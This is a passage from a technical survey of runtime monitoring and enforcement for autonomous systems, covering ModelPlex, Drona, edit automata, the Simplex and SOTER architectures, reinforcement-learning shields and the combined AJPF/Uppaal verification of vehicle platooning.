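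An obvious way to monitor the tank is to check that 0 ≤ x ≤ m, but this check fails only once the tank has already overflowed. ModelPlex instead compares successive measurements and checks whether the model could have moved from one to the next. If α stands for one cycle of the program, α∗ for any number of cycles, and a plus sign marks the new measurement, the condition is:

⟨α∗⟩(x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)

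The angle brackets mean that at least one run of the program, starting from the old values, ends with the new ones. A computer could not easily check this formula during operation, because it contains a loop, arbitrary choices and differential equations. ModelPlex therefore uses a theorem prover to simplify it before the system runs. The prover tries to show that the formula is always true, which is impossible because some pairs of measurements do not fit the model. The arithmetic conditions that it cannot prove become the monitor:

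−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε ∧ x + f⁺t⁺ ≥ 0

Suppose the tank holds at most 10 litres, it now contains 9, and the controller acts every 2 seconds. The maximum permitted inflow is (10 − 9)/2 = 0.5 litres per second.

| Flow (litres per second) | Measured amount after 2 s (litres) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.8 | All conditions hold |
| 0.8 | 10.6 | Violation: the flow exceeds 0.5 |
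| 0.4 | 9.9 | Violation: the model predicts 9.8 |

In the last row, the tank has not overflowed, but something has happened that the model does not explain, such as a faulty valve. As with EAASL, the violation means the proof no longer applies.

Mitsch and Platzer proved by induction that if the system starts in a permitted state and every pair of successive measurements satisfies the monitor's conditions, then every measured state is safe. Each pair corresponds to a possible run of the model, and joining these runs gives another possible run, because the model may repeat its cycle any number of times. The model can therefore reach the latest measured state from the starting state, and the original proof showed that every state the model can reach from a permitted start is safe.

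### Acting before the tank overflows

In the second row of the table, the tank has already overflowed by the time the measurements are compared. ModelPlex therefore also generates a controller monitor, which checks each command before it reaches the valve and would reject a flow of 0.8. The controller itself can be unverified, as long as the monitor checks every command and a safe alternative is available. AJPF, by contrast, verifies the controller's own code.

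A prediction monitor accounts for disturbances in the physical process. It checks whether the chosen command would keep the system safe until the next cycle if the real behaviour differed from the model by up to a fixed bound, which the engineer has to supply. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no guarantee is possible if this difference is unbounded. The bound is also needed to draw any conclusions about the time between measurements, when the monitor receives no data.

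On a real tank, a monitor that checks the exact equation x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ would report violations very often, because sensors are never perfectly accurate. Engineers can make the monitor more tolerant by including measurement errors and disturbances in the model, but they then have to prove that a more complicated model is safe. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose exact state cannot be observed.

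Without this extra work, the monitor can miss a faulty sensor. Suppose the sensor in the example always reads half a litre low. It shows 9 litres when the tank contains 9.5, and after 2 seconds at a flow of 0.4 it shows 9.8 when the tank has received enough to bring the true amount to 10.3. All the monitor's conditions hold, yet the tank has overflowed. The theorem is still correct because it concerns the values the monitor receives, which in this case are wrong.

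Turning the formula into a working program can introduce errors too. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds numbers, so a condition may appear to hold when it does not. Mitsch and Platzer avoid this by representing each number as an interval that contains the true value. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes later work on VeriPhy, a system that generates executable controllers from verified models. Its developers proved the interval arithmetic correct in the proof assistant Isabelle and built a verified checker for the proofs about the model, so users need to trust less unverified software.

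### Drona: assumptions learned from test flights

ModelPlex needs equations for the physical process, but robot makers often buy low-level controllers and have no exact model of them. *Combining Model Checking and Runtime Verification for Safe Robotics* (Desai, Dreossi and Seshia, 2017) addresses this problem for a surveillance drone. The paper's system, Drona, treats the flight controller as a black box and estimates from test flights how accurately it follows commands.

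The drone's high-level software plans a route as a series of straight segments, each flown with a command called `goto`. When checking this software, the researchers assumed that the drone stays near the line and reaches the end of the segment in time. The planner needs this assumption to avoid obstacles, since it chooses routes with a clear space around each line. The assumption for one segment is:

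goto(q_g, t, ε) := tube((q_i, q_g), ε) U[0,t] close(q_g, ε)

Here q_i is the starting point and q_g is the destination. The formula means that the drone stays less than ε from the line between them until it is less than ε from the destination, which must happen within time t. It is written in signal temporal logic, which is related to LTL and describes quantities that vary continuously over time.

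If ε is too small, the drone will often break the assumption, but if it is too large, the planner will reject safe routes. Desai and colleagues recorded more than 1,000 flights of different lengths and used linear regression to predict t and ε from the distance and direction of each segment. For example, the predicted ε grows by about 11 centimetres for each metre of distance.

They then flew the simulated drone 50 times around a tilted figure of eight, and all but two flights stayed within the predicted limits. The researchers therefore describe the learned limits as tight but not sound, meaning that the limits fit typical flights closely but don't cover every possible one. Because a flight can exceed them, the drone needs a monitor. For each new route, Drona generates a formula with the predicted limits and checks it during the flight.

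The monitor also measures how close the drone is to a violation. If ε is 1 metre and the drone is 0.3 metres from the line, the margin, called robustness, is 0.7 metres. It falls to 0.1 metres when the drone is 0.9 metres away, and is negative beyond 1 metre. The software can use a shrinking margin as a warning and react before the assumption fails. EAASL cannot provide this warning because it only checks whether an event fits its constraints.

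In simulations that ran the drone's real flight-control software, the monitor detected two parts of a flight where the drone strayed too far from its planned route. A separate monitor detected the drone coming within half a metre of an obstacle. The article reports no experiment in which the drone recovered after a violation was detected. A later paper on Drona, *Programming Safe Robotics Systems*, proposes triggering a recovery procedure automatically when the system departs from the model.

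The check of the high-level software was weaker than AJPF's proofs. Desai and colleagues call it model checking or "systematic testing", and they point out that it may not explore every state. It still found errors in about 3,500 lines of code, including one that let the drone take off with a low battery. Ordinary simulation had missed this error because the simulator always started with a full battery, an assumption about the world that nobody had written down.

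### Dividing a property between the two methods

A monitor can also check part of a property that is too hard for a model checker. Hinrichs and colleagues argued for this combination in a position paper, *Model Check What You Can, Runtime Verify the Rest* (2014). Ferrando and Malvone applied the idea to multi-agent systems, where one may want to know what a group of agents can achieve.

In alternating-time temporal logic, the formula ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩ψ means that the agents in group Γ have a strategy that achieves ψ whatever the other agents do. For example, one might want to prove that robots 1 and 2 can always deliver a package even if robot 3 gets in their way. If each robot knows only part of the situation but remembers everything it has observed, no algorithm can decide for every such formula whether it is true.

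The problem becomes decidable if every agent can always tell exactly which state the system is in. Ferrando and Malvone therefore search the model for smaller parts where this is true. They replace everything outside such a part with a single state and check pieces of the property in two ways:

- In the pessimistic version, no basic statement is true in the replacement state. If a piece of the property holds even here, it holds in the full model.
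- In the optimistic version, every basic statement is true in the replacement state. If a piece fails even here, it fails in the full model.

The procedure labels the states of the model with these results. It then removes the references to groups and strategies from the rest of the property, which leaves an ordinary LTL formula that a monitor can check on a real execution.

The removal changes what a verdict means. If the monitor observes that the package has arrived, this shows that the three robots can deliver it together, but not that robots 1 and 2 could have done so against robot 3, which may have helped. Ferrando and Malvone acknowledge this and describe a positive verdict as an approximation that generally assumes all the agents cooperate. They consider this approximation reasonable for swarms of robots with a common goal.

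A negative verdict establishes even less. If the robots fail to deliver the package, this shows only that some of their possible actions can lead to failure. They might still succeed with a different strategy. The researchers make this point in their introduction, but their main theorem wrongly treats a negative verdict as proof that even all the agents together cannot achieve the goal.

Ferrando and Malvone tested the procedure on randomly generated models, 10,000 for each level of missing information. It returned a positive or negative verdict in more than 80% of cases. Model checking took about 70% of the running time when the agents had complete information, and monitoring took about 90% when they had none. The researchers caution that results may differ for realistic systems, for which they had no standard set of examples. The 80% figure measures how often the procedure answered the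 simplified question, not how often the original group had a winning strategy. The monitor also does not check whether the other agents cooperated.

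## Acting on a violation: blocking actions and switching to a safe controller

The monitor in the cruise control study logged an error when the driver accelerated in unsafe conditions, but did not stop the car. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) classifies monitors by what they do about a violation. In runtime verification, the monitor only detects the violation. In runtime adaptation, it reacts afterwards to limit the damage or make a repetition less likely. In runtime enforcement, it sits between the system and its surroundings and changes, blocks or replaces an action before the violation happens.

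### What halting a program can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which rules a mechanism can enforce if it only observes a program's steps and can halt the program before the next one. Schneider describes such a mechanism as a security automaton. Before each step, the mechanism checks whether the automaton has a transition for that step from its current state, and halts the program if it doesn't. One example enforces the rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file, which would also be a sensible restriction on a language-model agent's tool calls. The automaton starts in a "no file read" state, where it accepts every step. Reading a file moves it to a "file read" state, which has no transition for sending a message, so the mechanism halts the program if it tries to send one.

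Mechanisms of this kind can enforce only safety properties. They have no access to future steps, so they must accept or reject a run based on its prefix so far. They cannot allow a forbidden prefix on the chance that a later step will repair it, because the run might end there. If they reject a run, they must do so after finitely many steps. Every forbidden run therefore has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair, which is the definition of a safety property. Schneider gives the example of a seller who must serve every customer who has paid. An automaton can prevent the seller from doing anything else after taking the money, but it still permits the seller to do nothing.

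Halting also cannot enforce some safety properties. A monitor with a clock can detect that a robot has not answered a request within five seconds, but halting the robot does not produce an answer. Schneider points out that no mechanism can stop time from passing, so halting cannot enforce a limit in seconds. It can enforce a limit in execution steps, since a halted program takes no more steps. Physical motion causes a similar problem, because a moving car keeps moving after a mechanism halts its control program.

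The mechanism must also detect every relevant step, and the program must not be able to tamper with the mechanism. In the file example, the program may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep in the system, and the rule holds only if the automaton recognizes them all.

### Suppressing and inserting actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors that can do more than halt a program. A suppression automaton can also drop individual actions, an insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can do both. The paper requires a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the property, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the behaviour of programs that already obey it. Soundness alone is easy to achieve by blocking every action.

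Their main example is a market where anyone who takes apples must pay for them. When a customer takes three apples, the edit automaton suppresses the action and records it. If the customer then pays for three apples, the automaton releases both actions together. If the customer does something else, the automaton issues a warning and aborts the transaction. An automaton that can only suppress actions would fail here, because it could not restore the suppressed action after the customer paid.

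What an edit automaton can enforce depends on how transparency is defined. Under the strict definition, the monitor must let each action of a valid run through before it processes the next. If the program can attempt any sequence of actions, edit automata then enforce exactly the safety properties, the same as an automaton that can only halt the program. This is because a monitor that alters an invalid prefix breaks transparency if later actions would have made the run valid.

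Under the weaker definition, the output only has to be equivalent to the original run. An edit automaton can then enforce any property of finite runs. It holds back all actions until the sequence so far satisfies the property, and then releases them.

This result is of limited use for robots, because a drone cannot delay a course correction until the rest of the flight shows whether it was allowed. Even an ordinary program may need the result of one action before it can choose the next. Ligatti and colleagues also note that a monitor may be unable to insert an action, for example because it lacks a password or cannot compute the action in time. A physical system usually has to replace an unsafe command immediately, so engineers have to prepare a safe replacement in advance.

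### The Simplex architecture

In the Simplex architecture, a simple, verified controller can replace a complex, unverified one. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two sorting programs, one slow but verified and the other fast but may contain errors. A verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items, so the output is always correct.

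A controller's commands are harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. One can still ask whether the fallback could recover from its consequences. At each check, the architecture works as follows:

1. The advanced controller, which nobody has verified, proposes a command.
2. A decision module predicts which states the system could reach before the fallback can take over at the next opportunity.
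3. If the fallback could keep the system safe from every one of these states, the command goes through.
4. Otherwise, the fallback takes control.

This test is stricter than checking that nothing bad has happened yet. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes allowed states, which satisfy the safety constraints now, from safe states, from which a given controller can keep satisfying them forever. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in an allowed state because it has not hit anything, but the state is not safe because the car cannot stop in time. Which states are safe depends on the fallback, so a car with better brakes has more safe states.

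*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the simplest version of the switching rule as a formula. If x is the current state, u_des the proposed command, u_b the fallback's command and C_S the set of safe states, the command that reaches the machine is

u_act = u_des if next(x, u_des) ∈ C_S, and u_b otherwise.

Here next(x, u_des) is the state that the model predicts one time step later. The rule is only as good as this prediction.

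The advanced controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a tight turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Auto GCAS system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In civil aviation, Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary controller that uses the older control laws of the 747. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

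The safety proof's independence from the advanced controller is the main advantage, because engineers can replace that controller with a newer version or a neural network without repeating the proof. But Hobbs and colleagues, who call this kind of protection runtime assurance, regard it as a supplement to confidence in the main controller, not a substitute for it.

### How early a car has to brake

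Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The decision module checks the distance every 0.1 seconds. The brakes take effect 0.5 seconds after the module switches to the fallback controller, and then slow the car at 5 m/s².

Braking from speed v at a rate b takes v²/(2b), here 400/10 = 40 metres. The car covers another 10 metres during the reaction delay, so it needs 50 metres from the moment of switching. But a module that waited until the distance was 50 metres could switch too late. If it measured 51 metres and let the controller continue, the next measurement would be 49, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 3 m/s. The car covers 2 metres between checks, so the module has to switch when less than 52 metres remain.

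This figure is for a car that keeps a constant speed until it brakes. The decision module has no information about what the advanced controller will do next, so it has to allow for the worst case. Suppose the car can accelerate at 3 m/s².

| Worst behaviour before braking | Distance before the next check | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 2.0 m | 10.0 m | 40.0 m | 52 m |
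| Acceleration until the next check | 2.0 m | 10.2 m | 41.2 m | 53 m |
| Acceleration until the brakes take effect | 2.0 m | 10.5 m | 47.5 m | 60 m |

Acceleration matters mostly because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The stopping distance therefore depends heavily on whether the switch cuts the engine at once or the old command stays in force during the delay. Checking twice as often would save only 1 metre at constant speed.

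The switching distance also depends on the road surface. If ice reduces the braking rate to 2 m/s², the braking distance rises to 100 metres and the car must switch with 112 metres left. A module set for a dry road would not switch until 52 metres were left, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 15 m/s. Stopping distance also increases with speed, so a fixed threshold such as the inspection robot's 5 centimetres is adequate only below a certain speed.

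### SOTER: switching to the fallback and back

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) builds this architecture into a programming language for robots. The programmer supplies an advanced controller, a safe controller, the set of safe states, a smaller set of "safer" ones, and the tests for switching. The compiler generates a decision module that runs every Δ seconds and switches to the safe controller if any commands could take the system out of the safe set within 2Δ. Once the system is in the safer set, the module returns control to the advanced controller. Many earlier designs had no principled way to do this.

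The module looks two intervals ahead because one interval may pass before the next check and another before the safe controller runs. In the braking example, the reaction delay replaces the second interval.

Desai and colleagues prove that the system never leaves the safe set if it meets these conditions:

- The safe controller can keep the system in the safe set indefinitely from any state in it.
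- No commands can take the system from the safer set out of the safe set within 2Δ.
- The decision module and both controllers run on time.

Another condition requires the safe controller to eventually bring the system into the safer set. The safety proof does not need this condition, but without it the advanced controller might never regain control.

The researchers applied SOTER to a surveillance drone, with separate protection for route planning, flight control and the battery. The battery's safe controller lands the drone. The decision module subtracts the most charge that any commands could use in 2Δ from the current charge. If the remainder would not be enough to land from the drone's maximum height, the module switches to the safe controller. It returns control to the advanced controller only when the charge is above 85%.

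In a test of flight control, the drone took 10 seconds on average to fly a short course with the advanced controller alone, but this controller sometimes caused collisions. It took 24 seconds with the safe controller alone and 14 seconds with SOTER switching between them. A further simulation covered 104 hours of flight and about 1,500 kilometres. The advanced controllers flew the drone more than 96% of the time, and the safe controllers took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times.

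The drone also crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In each case the decision module had switched to the safe controller, but the computer did not run it in time. The theorem assumes that every program runs on schedule, so these crashes do not contradict it. Sha had listed timeliness among the properties that engineers must verify in a Simplex system, along with the correctness of the fallback and its protection from faults in the complex software. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system would prevent these crashes, but they left that for future work.

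The study also simplified the drone's surroundings, with no wind and only stationary obstacles known in advance, and the researchers trusted the software that estimates the drone's position. They describe the safe set for flight control as the space without obstacles. Taken literally, this would not meet the first condition, because a drone flying fast toward a wall just ahead cannot avoid hitting it. The safe set has to take speed into account as well as position.

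### Shields for learned policies

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. It may try dangerous actions while it learns, and its final policy (its rule for choosing actions) may still include some. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) presents a shield, a program that permits the learner only safe actions. An algorithm computes the shield from a safety specification and a rough model of the environment.

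The algorithm treats the problem as a game. In each round the environment chooses what the learner observes, within the limits of the model, and the learner chooses an action. The learner loses if the specification is ever violated. The algorithm finds all the states from which the learner can guarantee that it never loses, whatever the environment does. The shield then permits exactly the actions that are certain to lead to one of these states.

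One of the examples is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second at all times. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The shield does not let the learner open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds of maximum inflow add 6 litres, which could raise the level from 93 litres to 99, but from 94 to the 100-litre limit. The 93-litre threshold follows from the rules about the level and the valve and is not itself written in the specification.

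A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the learner choose and replaces the action only if it is unsafe, so it also works with a policy that has finished learning. The designer can penalize the learner for unsafe choices, but this does not guarantee that the final policy will avoid them, so a post-posed shield has to stay in place after training.

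Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in two grid worlds, a simple driving simulation, the Atari game *Seaquest* and the water tank. In the driving simulation, the unshielded learner was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In *Seaquest*, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, but the score was about the same as without a shield. Computing a shield took at most two seconds for the grid worlds, the driving simulation and the water tank. These were small problems, and in the grid worlds the researchers had an exact model of the environment.

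The main weakness of shielding is that it needs a model, as Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge. The model can be much simpler than reality, but it must allow everything that can happen. If the environment does something the model excludes, the algorithm counts the game as won from then on, so the shield permits every action even though its guarantee no longer holds. A designer could instead treat such an event as an alarm, as with the monitors for proof assumptions, and switch to a fallback that does not rely on the model.

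### The price of enforcement

Enforcement makes a system slower or more cautious. With SOTER, the drone took 40% longer to complete its course than with the advanced controller alone. Longer intervals between checks and more pessimistic assumptions make the system switch further from danger, so the safe controller runs more often. Some methods reduce this effect by changing the advanced controller's command as little as possible instead of replacing it. Hobbs and colleagues cite the development of such methods as one reason runtime assurance has become popular.

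A safe system may also never finish its task. A delivery robot that stays in its charging station never hits anyone, and a shield built only from safety properties would allow this. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes adaptively repairing GR(1) specifications so that shields preserve liveness as well as safety. GR(1) is a fragment of LTL for specifications that require the system to meet its goals again and again, provided that the environment meets certain assumptions.

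Several enforcers can interfere with each other. Schneider's halting mechanisms combine easily, since the program only has to avoid every step that any of them forbids. Fallback controllers are harder to combine because each issues its own commands. SOTER requires that no two protected modules control the same output. Desai and colleagues leave open the case where one module's fallback is safe only if another module switches at the same time.

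The checks take time too. RoboSC is a language from which a tool generates controllers that enforce requirements on a robot's ROS modules. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026) report in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* that the extra communication lengthens the average controller cycle by about 957%, or 33.5 microseconds. The percentage is so high because the original cycle was very short; these figures imply about 3.5 microseconds. A car at 20 m/s moves less than a millimetre in the added time, so this average delay hardly matters for braking. SOTER's crashes suggest that occasional long delays are more dangerous than a small constant one. Luckcuck and colleagues note that a monitor that only logs violations avoids part of the overhead.

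The hardest cases have no safe fallback. A ground robot can often stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. Sometimes a fallback exists only if the system switches early enough. Once the drone's battery is too low for it to land, for example, the decision module can still detect the problem but has no safe controller to switch to.

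## Combining proofs about decisions with proofs about timing

AJPF has no clock, and a monitor can check a time limit only on the execution it observes. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) wanted to prove that time limits hold in all executions while still checking the agent's real code. No single tool could do both, so they used two model checkers and proved a theorem that combines the results. They revised the models and some of the figures in the 2017 journal version, which has the same title.

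A platoon is a line of vehicles on a motorway. A professional driver drives the first one, and the others follow automatically at short distances. Each vehicle has a Gwendolen agent that decides when to join or leave, while conventional controllers handle speed and steering. The researchers verified the agents and left the controllers to standard control engineering methods.

### The joining protocol

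Suppose a car wants to join the platoon in front of a member called X.

1. The car's agent asks the leader for permission.
2. If the platoon has not reached its maximum length, the leader tells X to drop back until there is a gap of about 17 metres.
3. When X reports that the gap is open, the leader sends the car an agreement.
4. The car's driver changes lane manually.
5. The agent switches on automatic speed control, and the car approaches the vehicle ahead.
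6. Once the car is within 20 metres of that vehicle, the agent switches on automatic steering and notifies the leader.
7. The leader tells X to close the gap to about 5 metres and then confirms that the car has joined.

To leave, a vehicle gets the leader's permission, drops back, and returns control to its driver, who changes lane. The leader handles only one request at a time. Otherwise a vehicle might leave while the one behind it was making room for a joining car, and the platoon might then close up and hit that car.

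The car must not change lane before X has made room, and the manoeuvre must take a predictable time. Checking the timing requires a clock. Checking the order of events involves several vehicles, which is too much for AJPF. AJPF produced a model with 1,396 states for a single agent, so three such agents could in principle be in 1,396³, or about 2.7 billion, combinations of states, although the protocol rules out most of them.

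### Timed automata and Uppaal

Uppaal is a model checker for timed automata. A timed automaton consists of locations, transitions between them, and clocks that all advance at the same rate. A transition can reset clocks to zero and can have a guard, a condition on the clocks that must hold when the automaton takes the transition. A location can have an invariant, a condition that must hold while the automaton stays there.

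For example, Kamali and colleagues assume that a car needs between 5 and 15 seconds to approach the vehicle ahead. One can model this with a location "approaching" and a clock c that starts from zero when the car enters that location. The invariant c ≤ 15 makes the car arrive within 15 seconds, and the guard c ≥ 5 on the outgoing transition prevents it from arriving in less than 5.

Several automata can run in parallel and synchronize through channels, where one automaton sends a signal and another receives it at the same moment. Uppaal then answers queries about the whole network:

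- `A[] p`: p is true in every state that any execution can reach.
- `E<> p`: at least one execution reaches a state where p is true.
- `p --> q`: whenever p is true, q eventually becomes true.

Uppaal cannot run Gwendolen code or refer to an agent's beliefs, so it needs an automaton that models the agent. A proof about that automaton applies to the code only if the two behave alike.

### Two abstractions

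For two vehicles, Kamali and colleagues write the whole system as

S = V₁ ‖ A₁ ‖ Comms ‖ A₂ ‖ V₂,

where ‖ means "running in parallel". A₁ and A₂ are the two agents. V₁ and V₂ are timed automata for the vehicles, including their controllers and surroundings, and Comms is a timed automaton for the messages between them. A prime marks a simplified version of a component.

AJPF runs the agent's real code in an environment without clocks. The researchers remove all time constraints from V and Comms, so "the message arrives within 3 seconds" becomes "the message eventually arrives". The resulting V′ and Comms′ over-approximate the timed versions.

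Uppaal keeps the clocks but uses a simplified agent, A′. This automaton reproduces only the order in which the agent receives information and sends messages and commands, and has no beliefs or intentions.

The requirements also split into two parts. Let φₐ be the part about the agents' beliefs and actions, and φₜ the part about timing. With ⊨ for "satisfies", the theorem is that if

(a) V₁′ ‖ A₁ ‖ Comms′ ⊨ φₐ,

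(b) V₂′ ‖ A₂ ‖ Comms′ ⊨ φₐ, and

(c) V₁ ‖ A₁′ ‖ Comms ‖ A₂′ ‖ V₂ ⊨ φₜ,

then S ⊨ φₐ ∧ φₜ. The proof has four steps:

1. By (a) and (b), φₐ holds for everything the untimed models can do. The timed models can do only some of these things, so φₐ still holds when V₁, V₂ and Comms replace the simplified versions.
2. Each agent's part of φₐ concerns only that agent's own beliefs and actions. The two results therefore remain true when both vehicles run together, and S satisfies φₐ.
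3. The agents' code contains no delays of its own, so A₁ and A₂ have the same timed behaviour as A₁′ and A₂′. The real agents can therefore replace the simplified ones in (c), and S satisfies φₜ.
4. Since S satisfies both parts, it satisfies φₐ ∧ φₜ.

The same argument works for more vehicles.

Dennis gives an example that combines two proofs. AJPF proved that a car never starts to join if it never believes it has the leader's agreement. Uppaal proved that whenever a car receives an agreement, X has already made room. Dennis concludes that a car never starts to join until there is room for it.

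This conclusion needs a slightly stronger result from AJPF, that the car does not change lane unless it already believes it has an agreement. The property as Dennis words it also holds for a car that changes lane first and gets the agreement a minute later, since that car does believe at some point that it has an agreement. Kamali and colleagues give both versions and treat the weaker one as an instance of the stronger. The agent's belief must also be true, meaning that the leader really sent the agreement.

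### Results and action times

Checking the agent's properties in AJPF took around 12 hours in the 2016 version. The journal version reports about 20 minutes with an environment that supplies only inputs the researchers considered realistic, though its conclusion still mentions 12 hours for some properties. AJPF verified the rule about lane changes and other properties, including that an agent never switches on automatic steering if it never believes it is close enough to the vehicle ahead.

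Uppaal checked a platoon of a leader and three other vehicles in less than 3 seconds. The check was fast because the leader handles one request at a time, so few events can happen in different orders. Uppaal confirmed that a completed join takes between 50 and 90 seconds and a completed departure takes between 30 and 50 seconds.

These figures follow from the times assumed for each action, which come from an engineering analysis of the controllers. However, the times printed in both versions of the study do not add up to the reported results. The last column of the table lists durations that would add up to them.

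| Step | Printed duration | Duration that fits the results |
|---|---|---|
| X opens the gap | 5–15 s | 15–25 s |
| The driver changes lane | 15–25 s | 15–25 s |
| The car approaches the vehicle ahead | 5–15 s | 5–15 s |
| X closes the gap | 5–15 s | 15–25 s |
| **Total for joining** | **30–70 s** | **50–90 s** |
| **Total for leaving** (change spacing, change lane) | **20–40 s** | **30–50 s** |

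With the printed times, a car could join in 30 seconds, so the lower limit of 50 seconds would have failed verification in Uppaal. The model probably used 15 to 25 seconds for a change of spacing, which gives both reported ranges exactly. The upper limits would hold either way. Kamali and colleagues treat the action times as parameters that depend on the type of vehicle, so anyone who applies the method has to measure them again.

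### Liveness and stuck executions

The first step of the proof works for liveness properties as well as safety properties. If every execution of the larger model eventually reaches some goal, so does every execution of a system that the model covers. But for liveness properties, it is harder both to prove the property in the larger model and to be sure that the model covers the system.

They are harder to prove because removing the clocks also removes the deadlines. If the untimed model lets a message wait forever, the agent may never get the reply it needs. One of the properties checked in AJPF is therefore that the agent eventually starts to change lane if its request eventually brings an agreement. AJPF does not establish that the agreement will come. The researchers used Uppaal to prove part of what is missing, namely that X eventually makes room after every request to join in front of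 it.

Coverage is a problem because a timed system can get stuck. Suppose an automaton can accept a message only during the first 4 seconds, and the message arrives after 5. The timed automaton stays in its current state forever, but without clocks it would accept the message and continue. If the untimed model contains no execution that stops at this point, a liveness property could be true of the model and false of the system. Safety properties are unaffected, because everything the system does before it gets stuck also happens in the untimed model. Carrying a liveness property over to the timed system therefore also requires a proof that the system never gets stuck in this way.

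The time limits for joining apply only to completed joins, so a platoon that no car ever managed to join would satisfy them.

### Assumptions behind the theorem

The theorem relates simplified models to more detailed ones, but the detailed models of vehicles and messages are also assumptions about the world. In the first environment written for AJPF, every attempt to change lane succeeded. The agent had no plans for a failed lane change, which AJPF could not detect because the situation never arose. The team found the omission in simulation, then corrected both the environment and the agent. Dennis later described the platooning environment as unstructured, but according to the journal version the inputs were restricted, and the proof does not cover completely unexpected ones.

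Messages were never lost in either model. Kamali and colleagues justify this by saying that a platoon dissolves if communication becomes unreliable, but the verified agent has no procedure for dissolving the platoon after a long delay or for keeping it safe during a short one. Adding these two procedures made the state space so large that AJPF could not verify any property.

Step 3 also requires A′ to behave like the real agent. In 2016, the researchers wrote the automaton by hand, then checked it by describing its behaviour in temporal formulas and verifying these on the agent's code. For the journal version, they developed an algorithm that starts from the 1,396 states AJPF had explored. It deletes internal beliefs and intentions, removes the 650 states this leaves empty, and merges states with the same contents and successors. This left 174 states, which further merging reduced to 34.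 They then converted the result by hand into a Uppaal automaton with 29 locations and added the timing.

The algorithm can record only what the agent did in AJPF's environment, so A′ lacks the agent's response to any input that never occurred there. Dennis notes that the simplified agent leaves out some unusual cases, such as an agreement that the car never requested. If the real agent reacts to such a message, the Uppaal proof does not cover what happens next.

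The agents' reasoning takes no time in the model, as in the satellite study. A delay of a few milliseconds would hardly matter in a one-minute manoeuvre, but nobody proved that the delay is always so short. *Real-Time BDI Agents* (Traldi, Bruschetti and colleagues, 2022) points out that BDI systems without an explicit representation of time may respond late or stop responding when overloaded. It proposes a control loop that manages goals, plans and actions according to deadlines and available resources. For an ordinary agent, one could add a maximum reasoning delay to A′ and repeat the check in Uppaal, but one would first have to establish that maximum.

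Finally, the theorem applies only if beliefs and time limits appear in separate parts of the requirement. For "The manoeuvre finishes within 5 seconds, and the agent believes it has started", Uppaal can check the time limit and AJPF can check the belief. Neither tool can check "Within 5 seconds, the agent believes it has started", because AJPF does not model time and Uppaal does not model beliefs. The platooning requirements happened to be separable. A time limit on the inspection robot's belief that it has stopped would not be separable, but one could set a limit on the stop command instead.

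### Adding space

The first study assumed that drivers change lanes safely. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) replaced this assumption with an automatic lane-change controller and a model of space on the road.

In this model, each vehicle has a reservation, the stretch of road it needs to operate safely, including the space it occupies and its braking distance. A vehicle that wants to change lane first claims space in the next lane, much like using a turn signal. If the claim overlaps with another vehicle's claim or reservation, there is a potential collision, so the controller waits. If the overlap persists beyond a set time, the controller abandons the attempt and informs the agent. If there is no overlap, or it clears in time, the controller turns the claim into a reservation. The vehicle then temporarily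 reserves space in both lanes, and releases the old lane when the move is complete.

The safety property is that no two reservations ever overlap:

□¬∃c: c ≠ e ∧ ⟨re(e) ∧ re(c)⟩

Here re(e) stands for the space that vehicle e has reserved, and the angle brackets mean "somewhere on the road". The researchers reused an earlier proof, written in the proof assistant Isabelle, that this property holds for any vehicles that follow certain rules. They then only had to show that the new controller follows the rule for lane changes, which is never to turn a claim into a reservation during a potential collision. The other components of the platoon can restrict what the controller does but cannot make it break this rule.

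The proof also assumes that all vehicles keep their distance from those in front and behind, and that vehicles outside the platoon obey the same lane-change rule. On a public motorway, human drivers will sometimes get too close to other vehicles and break the lane-change rule.

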